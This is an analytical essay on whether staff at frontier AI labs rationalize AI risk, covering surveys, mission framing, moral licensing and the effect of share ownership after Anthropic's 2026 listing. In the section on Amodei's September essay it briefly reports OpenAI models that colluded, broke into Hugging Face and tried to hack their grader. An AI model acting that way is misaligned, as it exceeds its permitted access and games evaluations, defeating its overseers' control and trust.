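Survey respondents estimated when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Staff and US adults had similar views of what AI can do now, but 91 percent of staff thought AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of adults. (The figure for adults had risen to 44 percent when Morning Consult surveyed a new sample in September.) On average, staff also expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28 percent of theirs.

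The other topics were how widely people would adopt AI, how independently it would work, how much time it would save, and whether people who lost their jobs would find new ones. The survey did not cover catastrophic risk. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among staff and the public. So Anthropic staff don't seem to have a special theory of why automation is harmless to workers. But people might reason quite differently about human extinction, which is a much greater harm than unemployment.

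The 91 percent figure does provide some indirect evidence about whether staff think AI is dangerous. Most of those who answered can't easily reassure themselves that AI will never be powerful enough to do much harm. They could still believe that their company will keep powerful AI under control. An employee who believes this would give the same answer about Nobel prizes as one who is terrified.

In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, and 64 percent said they worried about losing jobs to AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. It would be useful to ask lab staff a similar question, and more useful to ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is.

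The best comparison would probably be with academic AI researchers, who also understand the technology but mostly don't work for the companies selling it. If lab researchers gave much lower estimates of the risk than academics did, that would be some evidence for the strong form, although it might just mean that worried researchers avoid the labs. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* is a weak substitute. Pew compared the public with AI experts in 2024 and found the experts much more enthusiastic, though both groups worried that regulation would be too weak. AI experts are a much broader group than lab staff, and many may have changed their minds since 2024.

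### When the job is just a job

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, signed the letter and commented that the world was "locked in a deadly race". Gao does not think that this view is typical of people at the labs. In the comments on the LessWrong post about a hypothetical company that gambles with the world, Gao guessed that fewer than half of lab employees took the risk of extinction seriously. One reader called the answer "insane", since the heads of the labs kept warning of human extinction. The reader asked how people who worked together every day and saw the same evidence could disagree so much, and wondered whether the labs had a taboo against discussing it.

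Gao thought this was normal and that no taboo was needed to explain it. The average Amazon employee probably doesn't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones, and Gao doubted that the average employee of Waymo, the self-driving car company, has very strong beliefs about the future of self-driving. People avoid projects they think are completely doomed, and they like working on fashionable things. But for most of them "their job is just a job". They care about their pay, whether they enjoy the work, whether their colleagues are pleasant, and their families and homes. They generally don't try to settle deep philosophical disagreements with coworkers.

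Gao added that it is hard for leaders to make employees believe anything in particular. Once a company has more than about ten people, keeping a common culture takes constant effort, and OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year that Gao had been there. Groups of recruits from Google or Amazon had brought those companies' cultures with them.

Another reader objected that AI differs from delivery drones because an AI catastrophe would kill the employees too. Someone else replied that something can affect your life enormously without your forming an opinion about it, let alone acting on one.

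Gao's guess is one insider's impression. An anonymous Anthropic signatory gives nearly the opposite one, saying that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. Both impressions may be accurate, since researchers at Anthropic could discuss little else at lunch while most of OpenAI's sales staff never think about it.

### Disbelief, indifference and rationalization

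An employee may have read the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, found them weak and concluded that the risk is tiny. This is disbelief, and she may be right. A colleague who has never thought much about the question is indifferent. A disbeliever is rationalizing only if she holds her view because it makes her job easier to live with.

Kunda's account of motivated reasoning doesn't obviously apply to indifferent employees, because someone who has never faced an unwelcome conclusion has had none to argue against. Some people may avoid the subject because they suspect they wouldn't like the answer, and they are harder to classify. Indifference also doesn't confirm the strong form of the prediction, because an indifferent engineer hasn't concluded that the danger is small. She may still help to build a dangerous system as effectively as someone who has reached that conclusion.

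A survey with only a question about the probability of extinction could not distinguish these cases, since all of these employees might answer 1 percent. It would at least need a "don't know" option. In the August survey, 12 to 21 percent of US adults chose "don't know", depending on the question. Anthropic staff could skip a question but did not have that option. If the poll had included a question about extinction in the same format, some employees with no real opinion would probably have made up a number.

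### Does the strong form survive at each lab?

The strong form of the claim is least plausible at Anthropic. About a tenth of the staff signed the letter within a day, including the chief executive, several co-founders and the head of pretraining, and most survey respondents expect extremely capable AI within a few years. The company's research leaders are therefore unlikely to be convinced that the work is safe. The other nine-tenths of the staff might be less worried, and the company has grown so fast that its newer employees may think quite differently from its founders.

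The strong form clearly fails for some senior people at OpenAI, since the chief scientist and the chief research officer both signed. It could still be true of most staff, but if Gao is right, many of them are indifferent and haven't persuaded themselves of anything. The company's message has also changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) noted that Altman had adopted a more optimistic tone and had told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". By July 2026 he was talking publicly about the need to slow down. Some OpenAI employees may have signed because they had long been afraid, and others because the company had come to share their view or because they had adopted its new position.

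There is less evidence about Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, while the leaders of its parent company, Google, do not. Fewer than 2 percent of staff signed, but the signatories included DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety. This is enough to show that some senior people take the danger seriously, but it provides almost no evidence about everyone else.

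Each of Meta's 62 signatures may be stronger evidence. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reports. Meta staff who signed were publicly taking a different position from the head of their company, so they probably meant it. But 62 people are a very small part of Meta, and the rest could easily agree with Zuckerberg. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's xAI was missing from the list. Its employees may think their work is safe, or they may be worried and have decided not to say so.

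## What does a mission to make AI safe do to judgement?

Some of the people who signed the July letter build the capabilities that it warned about. A suitable mission gives them a way to reconcile their work with the warning. Mission framing presents a company's work as a service to humanity, so that the company's success counts as a moral good. If the mission is to make AI safe, an employee who believes everything her chief executive says about extinction can conclude that she should work harder.

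### How a sale comes to count as a safety measure

The reasoning usually starts from the modest claim that people who care about safety should be among those building the most capable models, because they can then study the models' faults and show others that careful methods work. Staying at the front takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so the company needs customers and investors. Customers want the best model available, so the company has to release new ones about as often as its rivals do. Each step follows fairly naturally from the last, so an employee can come to see even a sales contract as part of the work of making AI safe.

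Suppose an engineer at a lab whose mission is to make AI safe is deciding whether to ask for another month of tests before a release. At an ordinary company, she would be weighing safety against money, and she would probably notice that she was. At the lab, a delay also seems to reduce safety, because it gives a month's lead to a rival she trusts less. She may still ask for the month. But if she doesn't, she won't feel that she put profit first, so she might be less likely to check her reasoning.

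The high stakes make the problem worse. About 8 billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. An engineer who thinks her company's lead does that much good can justify almost any ordinary harm along the way. But nobody can measure whether the lead lowers the chance of extinction or raises it by the same amount, which would mean 800,000 more deaths in expectation, so her belief is open to motivated reasoning.

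The reasoning may still be correct. A surgeon who says her hospital must stay solvent to treat patients is right, even though it pays her salary. But she can compare her hospital's death rate with other hospitals' to check whether the pursuit of income has begun to harm patients, whereas AI labs have no comparable figure for catastrophes.

### How OpenAI's mission changed

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders announced that they wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They evidently thought that needing to make a profit could interfere with that goal.

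OpenAI's 2018 charter gave the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. This claim is the first step of the reasoning above. A year later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power.

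The company's tax filings kept the phrase about financial return for longer, and for a few years they also included the words "safely benefits humanity". In its filing for 2024, OpenAI dropped both and used the charter's wording, which has remained its mission statement. Dropping "safely" may mean little, since the charter discusses safety at length. The change in how OpenAI talked about money seems more important. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent kept a stake worth about $130 billion, and OpenAI pointed out that the company's success would give the nonprofit more to spend on good causes.

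Revised wording doesn't prove that anyone's beliefs changed, and the founders may have underestimated what the work would cost. But an employee in 2015 who heard that revenue was driving a decision had grounds to object that this went against the mission, while an employee today could take it as a sign that the mission was going well.

### Redescribing the job

Ashforth, whose model of corruption described how newcomers learn excuses from their colleagues, also studied how people justify work that others look down on. *How Can You Do It?* (1999), which he wrote with Glen Kreiner, drew on earlier studies of jobs that society regards as physically, socially or morally tainted, and found that workers tend to defend them in three ways.

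Workers reframe the job by giving it a better purpose. Funeral directors say they help the bereaved, and exotic dancers say they provide a kind of therapy. Workers also recalibrate, changing how much weight they give each part of the job so that a small but admirable part seems to define the whole. They may also refocus on things that carry no stigma, such as the pay or the skill involved.

All three could happen at a lab. An engineer might describe making AI more powerful as making it safe, judge the whole company by its small safety team, or just enjoy solving hard technical problems. Ashforth and Kreiner also argued that stigma can draw workers together and strengthen the culture through which they share these ways of seeing their work. AI engineers have prestigious jobs, so this pressure is probably weaker for them, though it may grow as more of the public fears AI.

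Their article builds a theory from other people's fieldwork, so it can't show how often such descriptions are false. Public defenders, another of their examples, correctly say that they protect constitutional rights when they represent people accused of terrible crimes.

### Do good works make people behave worse?

Psychologists have tested a related idea called moral licensing, in which doing something good makes people feel freer to do something bad. An example would be an engineer who feels free to skip a safety check because she gave to charity that morning. If she instead skips it because she thinks a faster release will save lives, she is relying on the mission to justify it, which the licensing experiments have not tested directly. They are still relevant to whether working for a company that does good could make staff less careful.

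The best-known workplace evidence is an experiment by the economists List and Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*. They hired more than 1,500 people for real paid work and introduced corporate good works for some of them. The participants were gig workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, according to Chicago Booth. The good works led 24 percent more workers to shirk their main duties, so for every 100 who would have shirked anyway, about 124 did. List and Momeni think that working for a firm that does good gave people a sense of moral credit, which made them more willing to harm the firm by shirking.

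These workers were in a very different position from employees of a frontier lab. They cheated an employer they hardly knew on unimportant tasks, whereas an AI engineer who neglects a safety test would put the public at risk, and perhaps damage a career. Other research suggests the opposite effect. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, surveyed full-time American workers and found that an employer's good works made them less likely to say they would lie to it. The workers seemed to feel worse about behaving badly towards a company that was doing good. People may not behave as they say they would, so List and Momeni's measure of conduct is stronger evidence. But a good cause could plausibly make some employees careless and others more conscientious.

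The wider research on licensing has a mixed record. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken et al., 2015) estimated the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who had just done something good would behave worse than about 62 percent of people who hadn't. The review also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals favoured positive results and that the true effect is smaller.

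Some of the original experiments on moral licensing have not been replicated. In 2009 Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity and cooperated less. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports repeat experiments with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which found the effect. By contrast, Monin and Miller found in 2001 that people who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man better, and Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, notes that Many Labs 3, a large replication project, confirmed this result but found a smaller effect.

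Later reviews suggest that licensing depends on the circumstances. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017), in *Moral licensing*, found that its strength varies between cultures and, according to Donnelly's summary, is greater in Western samples. Ferguson (2024) combined 217 results from 31,242 people and found that good deeds reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people then did something bad. That may be why the repeats of the 2009 experiment failed, since donating less is a failure to do good rather than a misdeed. Shirking paid work and skimping on a safety test are both closer to misdeeds.

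*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants to compare people who were watched with people who were not. After a correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 standard deviations when someone was watching and almost exactly zero when nobody was. The data were about nine times more likely if licensing occurs in front of others than if it doesn't, and they favoured the absence of licensing in private by about the same ratio. List and Momeni's result doesn't fit this finding well, because online workers usually have nobody watching them, although their employer does see what they submit.

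If moral licensing happens mainly in front of others, good deeds probably work by protecting people's reputations, and may not change what they privately think is right. Moral licensing is therefore poor evidence that a mission changes sincere beliefs. It could still matter at a lab, where staff work in front of colleagues and a reputation for caring about safety might make a risky decision easier to propose. But the stronger reason to expect a mission to affect belief is that it gives staff the respectable-looking case that Kunda described.

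### Amodei's argument for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of a lab's mission. Amodei starts from the benefits of AI and argues for a policy of slower progress, using mission framing along the way. The first news reports described the essay as his call for a slowdown. He published it on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

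Amodei begins with what AI could do for people. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has personal reasons to want this. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei opens his essays this way, and complains that he asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

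Amodei then says that commercial incentives can worsen the risks of AI, including loss of control. He argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has looked for a "middle way" of building carefully while also succeeding commercially, so that other companies start to compete on safety. He calls this a race to the top.

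If everyone stopped building AI, people would lose the benefits, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian governments might get ahead. But neither would follow if Anthropic alone had never existed, because OpenAI and Google would have built AI anyway. The dilemma therefore doesn't justify Anthropic by itself, and Amodei also needs to claim that Anthropic makes the other companies more careful. He makes that claim in a second essay in November. There he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but also says that the race to the top works better if Anthropic is in the lead, which would make a larger market share useful for safety.

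In the September essay he then says that the middle way is no longer enough. Since about the summer, AI has been helping to build its successors, and progress has sped up drastically. He was also alarmed by a group of OpenAI models that worked together, broke into Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them. He warns other companies not to dismiss this as OpenAI's failure, since similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

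Amodei proposes three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access that employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but outside evaluation does not necessarily slow a company down. The limits on speed depend on competitors and governments. Amodei adds that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

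This was a large change of position. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. Someone who distrusts him could say that a mission that justified going fast in January and slowing down in September rules out very little. But he had also written in January that stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" might make much stronger action necessary, and by September he thought he had seen such evidence. People who change their minds honestly often say beforehand what would persuade them. His condition was vague enough, though, that he could largely decide for himself when it had been met.

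### Karpf's criticism

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, responded within days. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". In the longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he says that he thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but that good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways".

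His main evidence is that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. Amodei, who has pledged to give away most of his shares, could reply that the money pays for safety research and keeps a careful company in the lead. He may be right, but a chief executive with a safety mission can say this about almost any profitable decision, so outsiders learn little about his priorities from hearing it.

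Karpf also objects to the outside evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that the law and the threat of heavy fines back those supervisors. He expects the industry to absorb evaluators who lack that backing, because someone who sits in Anthropic's office and does much the same work as its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the result would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. This objection holds even if everyone is sincere, which makes it more useful than an argument about Amodei's character.

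"Cannot be aligned" is too strong as a general claim. A model that deletes customers' files is both unsafe and bad for sales, so fixing it serves both conscience and profit. RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the two fit together "a bit too neatly", because the company that warns most loudly about AI is also best placed to do well under tight regulation. Both critics may be partly right. Amodei could be choosing, without noticing, the safety measures that suit Anthropic and overlooking those that would cause it to lose its lead. Lawfare raises a milder version of this worry, advising policymakers to take Amodei's views seriously but remember that his stake in the company may affect his analysis.

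### The mission as a standard

Staff can also use a mission to challenge the company. The British American Tobacco managers defended cigarettes as legal, which gave employees no promise to hold the company to. Anthropic has told its employees that it exists to make AI safe, so they can object as loyal members of the company when it does something unsafe. The delinquents Sykes and Matza described appealed to a higher loyalty to excuse breaking a rule, but people can also make the same kind of appeal to refuse an order.

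Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman. People now make the same complaint about Anthropic. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Some former allies ask whether the company has already betrayed its founding principles. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company was still true to its vision and had sought to create a race to the top.

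The September essay is some evidence for this more hopeful view. If the mission only excused commercial growth, Amodei would have had little reason to say publicly, two months before selling shares, that his industry was moving too fast. He reached that conclusion from the mission, and employees can now quote him if Anthropic speeds up. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic accepts a serious commercial loss for safety when its rivals won't.

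Employees can enforce a specific mission more easily than a vague one. OpenAI's charter promised that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Staff can at least ask whether such a project exists, though executives would probably find reasons to say that no rival qualifies. Anthropic's "race to the top", in which it leads so that other labs will copy its safety practices, has no such condition. If other labs copy the practices, the strategy is working, but if they don't, that looks like a reason for Anthropic to lead for longer and try harder to influence them.

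The employees best placed to object may also find it hardest to see that anything is wrong. Someone who joined a lab to save the world knows its promises better than a colleague who came for the salary, and cares more when the company breaks them. But the mission is probably part of her identity, and to see that something is wrong, she would have to accept that she may have spent years making the world more dangerous.

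## Do company shares change what employees believe?

Shares give employees a financial reason to want their company to succeed, in addition to the moral reason its mission gives them. Frontier labs pay their staff partly in shares and in options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. These usually vest over several years, meaning that employees gradually come to own them as they keep working there. Employees who leave lose whatever has not yet vested.

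Research on lawsuits, auditors and bankers gives some reason to expect that the employees with the most shares would be the least worried about AI, as they would be if money shaped belief in a simple way. But this doesn't fit well with what senior people at the labs say.

### How much is at stake at Anthropic?

Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each before its stock began trading on 19 November 2026. At that price, its employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people, as Fore reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026).

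The $232 billion probably doesn't include the holdings of the seven founders, who each had about $19.9 billion. According to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026), company filings show that employees held about 1.8 billion options, at an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At $83 a share, these come to about $235 billion, which accounts for the whole estimate without the founders' ordinary shares. If the estimate did include the founders, the average for everyone else would be less than $18 million.

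Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the limit for this group as 315 million shares, so the group must have held roughly 3 billion. But the group also includes former employees, directors and consultants. If the $232 billion covers some of their shares too, current staff have less than $44 million each on average.

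The average is also much higher than what a typical employee has. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee had roughly $10 million.

A one-third fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $15 million and the median employee over $3 million. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $81.91 three trading days later. The average employee therefore lost about $8 million on paper in less than a week. An engineer who asks for another month of tests is unlikely to move the price much, but if Anthropic stopped building frontier models, its shares would presumably fall by far more than a third.

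Most employees can't yet sell most of what they own. They can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its results for 2026, and the restrictions on the rest lift in stages over the following year. An average employee who sold all she could on the first day would have received about $4.4 million before tax. That might make her more independent, because she could afford to quit, and being able to do so is one of the safeguards that 80,000 Hours recommends. But about $40 million of her wealth would still depend on the share price.

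In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees also sold about $6.6 billion in shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

### Can an interest change an honest judgement?

People often come to think that the answer they would gain from is the fair one. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on this. In the best known, pairs of people read the same papers about a motorcyclist who had collided with a car and was suing the driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed what a judge had awarded, and a close guess earned a bonus. People playing the motorcyclist still guessed about $14,500 more than people playing the driver.

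When people learned which side they were on before reading the papers, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. The researchers concluded that people evaluate information selectively as they take it in. An engineer who studied the arguments about AI risk before a lab gave her shares might therefore judge them more fairly than a colleague who first came across them at work. But both will already own shares when they read new test results, so the shares could bias how they judge those results.

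Conflicts of interest can compromise even experienced professionals without their noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms. The auditors read five difficult cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor.

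These auditors had good reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. However, when the auditors worked out the right figures for themselves, the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance.

In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tried to separate the effect of money from the effect of taking a side. They put 112 people into groups of four, with the buyer and the seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated what the company was worth, and earned extra for coming close to the $14 million a panel of professors had settled on. The sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers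 realized that their role had influenced them, but thought it had shifted their estimates by less than $1 million.

The way the researchers paid the advisers made no clear difference to these private estimates. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with more work. Even advisers on the flat fee made estimates that favoured their clients. The sums were tiny and there were only 56 advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of money, and it can't show what $44 million would do. But it suggests that a lab employee who refused all shares would still be biased in the company's favour, because she works there.

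### Bankers in the housing boom

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many people on Wall Street earned large bonuses from securitization, the business of turning home loans into investments that could be sold. Many people later assumed that these bankers had known a crash was coming. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked what these bankers had done with their own homes.

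"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property deals of 400 mid-level securitization managers, most of them drawn from the attendee list of the industry's main conference in 2006. It compared them with 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers. Managers who foresaw the crash should have sold property between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

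In 2005, the managers instead bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one about 12 times per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. They also sold less than either group that year. Over the whole decade, their homes performed significantly worse as investments. They were risking their own money, so their confidence in housing was presumably sincere.

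This is some of the best evidence that people close to a danger can fail to see it while profiting from the work that causes it. But it doesn't show that the profit caused them to miss the danger. Optimists about housing may have been more likely to choose careers in mortgages, or the crash may have been too hard for anyone to predict. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between such explanations, and that some managers may have bet against housing in ways that don't appear in property records.

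The managers' purchases also reflect their views on house prices in general, not on the risky loans they were packaging. In emails later uncovered in lawsuits, people in the business called some of these products garbage. A banker could believe the market was sound while knowing that a particular product was not. Similarly, an engineer might know that one safety test was poor and still sincerely believe her company would come through safely.

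It would be hard to repeat the study by tracking AI employees' share sales, because someone with $44 million in one company would be wise to sell some however confident she felt. The bankers' situation also differed from that of AI staff because the bankers' chief executives were not warning the public about a crash.

### Owners and bad news

Owning something doesn't always make people more hopeful about it. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2019), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, had people on Mechanical Turk buy shares in three of six imaginary goods. Each good had a fixed chance of rising in price each round, but participants didn't know what that chance was. The goods looked identical at the start, so which ones a person owned was effectively random. For 15 rounds, participants watched the prices and estimated each good's chance of rising, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

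The 410 people who showed that they understood the task reacted more strongly to news about goods they owned. When a good had gained more than 20 percent, owners put its chance of rising about 5 percentage points higher than non-owners who had seen the same prices. When a good had lost value, owners put the chance about 2 points lower than non-owners did. Non-owners' estimates were close to what a statistician would have calculated from the same information.

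Hartzmark and colleagues think this pattern arises because owning something makes people pay more attention to the latest news about it and read too much into that news. When the researchers asked people only about goods those people did not own, they overreacted too. The researchers point out that motivated reasoning doesn't explain the pattern, because it would have made owners more optimistic whatever the news.

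The participants were judging how well an investment would do, not whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The same event can raise both the expected return on shares and the risk of catastrophe. If a new model can do a month of engineering work unaided, the company's shares will probably rise, but the model may also be harder to control. An employee who follows such news closely because she owns shares could become both more excited about the company and more frightened of AI.

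### Should safety staff own shares?

In late 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying the risks of AI, announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Carlsmith thinks AI has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. In the online discussion that followed, Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares in the company. Scholl thought anyone with such a job should first make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune if they concluded it was unsafe to train or release the next model.

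Another Anthropic employee, who also owned shares, replied that they were confident the shares added very little to their other biases. The employee admitted to many of these, including the influence of friends at work, the wish to keep a secure, high-status job and the pleasure of having inside information. The employee had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember ever thinking about the shares while doing so.

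A reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. That is a reasonable worry, as a survey of hospital doctors in training shows. In *Of principles and pens* (2001), Steinman and colleagues asked them about gifts from drug companies, such as pens and free lunches, and 105 of 117 replied. Sixty-one percent said the companies' promotions didn't influence what they prescribed, but only 16 percent thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Some may have been right about themselves, but they can't all have been right about both themselves and their colleagues. Every doctor who disapproved of the pens or the lunches had still accepted them.

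The Anthropic employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take such an assurance on trust. The employee's account of the other biases is also plausible, since the advisers on a flat fee still leaned towards their clients. One participant in the discussion concluded instead that safety staff should both turn down shares and plan how to resist the opinions of the people they spend their days with.

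Carlsmith took the objection seriously. He thought shares might distort his judgement about whether a model is safe. They might also give him a conflict of interest, because he could know that the best choice for the world would be bad for his finances. He added that a salary creates some of the same pressure, since an employee who makes trouble may lose it.

He nevertheless decided to accept the shares for now, and to give them up later if his role or the wider situation made that seem right. He wanted to be able to donate a lot of money, but he also said openly that he cared about security, freedom to choose his future work and helping his family. This candour is some evidence that he was not rationalizing, because someone who was would probably have mentioned only the donations.

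Employees may find it harder to refuse shares later than at the start. Anthropic was worth far less when Carlsmith joined than when it listed a year later, so refusing any shares it promised him when he joined would now cost him several times as much. This resembles the incrementalism that Ashforth and Anand described, except that the pressure grows with the share price, without anyone having to ask him for anything.

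Carlsmith also asked what the general rule on shares should be. A lab could pay its safety staff entirely in cash, with the same total value as their colleagues' pay. If it expected them to refuse shares and accept less, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making AI more capable, especially to good researchers who care about both safety and money. Another commenter thought employees with shares might be more persuasive inside the company, because they could tell colleagues that a delay would cost them money too. That wouldn't help with the public, which has trouble telling what is in a company's interest.

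### Shares that will go to charity

Many Anthropic employees plan to give much of their money away. One employee in the same discussion said that the company matches donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. This employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half.

Suppose an early employee with $44 million in shares pledges half to charity. The company adds $66 million to her $22 million, so charities will receive $88 million. If the share price then fell by a third, the half she keeps would lose about $7 million, but the charities would lose about $29 million. If they could save a life for every $5,000, nearly 6,000 more people would die. So she could come to believe, without being greedy, that a delay that hurts the share price would lead to more deaths.

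The money might save those lives, so she has a real reason to care about the share price. But she can estimate the lives saved far more easily than the risk she has to weigh against them. If rushing a release raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would kill 8,000 people in expectation, which is more than the donations would save. No safety test can detect a difference that small, so she would have to guess the risk.

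Planning to donate can even increase someone's financial stake in the company. The same employee thought that colleagues who had been able to sell some shares earlier had often used the proceeds to exercise options and buy more, since for tax reasons this could greatly increase what they could eventually donate. The larger donation depends on the share price holding up.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which Fore says could together come to more than $100 billion. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of what they do, though each would still keep about $4 billion. They still have a reason to care about the share price, because a fall of a third would cut each founder's planned donations by more than $5 billion. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares at the listing, less than 2 percent of what they own, so nearly all the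 money they have promised still depends on how well Anthropic does.

If an employee plans to fund AI safety research with money from her shares, a higher share price would let her fund more of it, so her donations become almost impossible to separate from the company's mission.

### Do the biggest shareholders worry least?

Senior employees who joined a lab early usually own the most shares, but they don't seem to be the least worried about AI. Research leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the July letter, and at least one insider has reported that worry tends to rise with seniority. The letter may exaggerate this pattern, since its organizers seem to have sought out senior staff, but the pattern is still hard to reconcile with the idea that money is the main influence on how dangerous people think AI is.

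Owning shares could make employees less worried about AI, even if other factors hide the effect. Early employees joined when the labs were small and attracted more people who already feared AI, and senior staff usually learn first what the newest models can do. Both groups might be even more worried if they owned no shares. Shares may also matter most to people who own fewer of them. A junior engineer who lost a third of $1 million might have to give up the house she was about to buy, whereas losing a third of $19.9 billion would barely change how a founder lives.

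A better test would compare people who are alike in everything except their shares. Companies often promise a new employee a certain dollar amount of stock and convert it into shares at the current price. When the price is rising fast, two engineers who start the same job a year apart can end up with shares worth very different amounts. If the richer engineer in such pairs were consistently less worried about the work, money would be a plausible cause, although the lab might also have started to attract a different kind of recruit during that year.

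Following the same people over time would be better still. If Anthropic had asked its staff about catastrophic risk when it polled them in August, three months before the listing, a second poll this winter could show whether sudden wealth changed anyone's answer.

### What is money most likely to change?

Shares could affect how dangerous an employee thinks AI is, whether she thinks it is right to keep building it, or only what she says and does. The bankers' homes are the best evidence for an effect on judgements of danger. But at a lab whose leaders warn of extinction, money can probably change employees' views on whether the work is acceptable more easily than their views on how dangerous it is.

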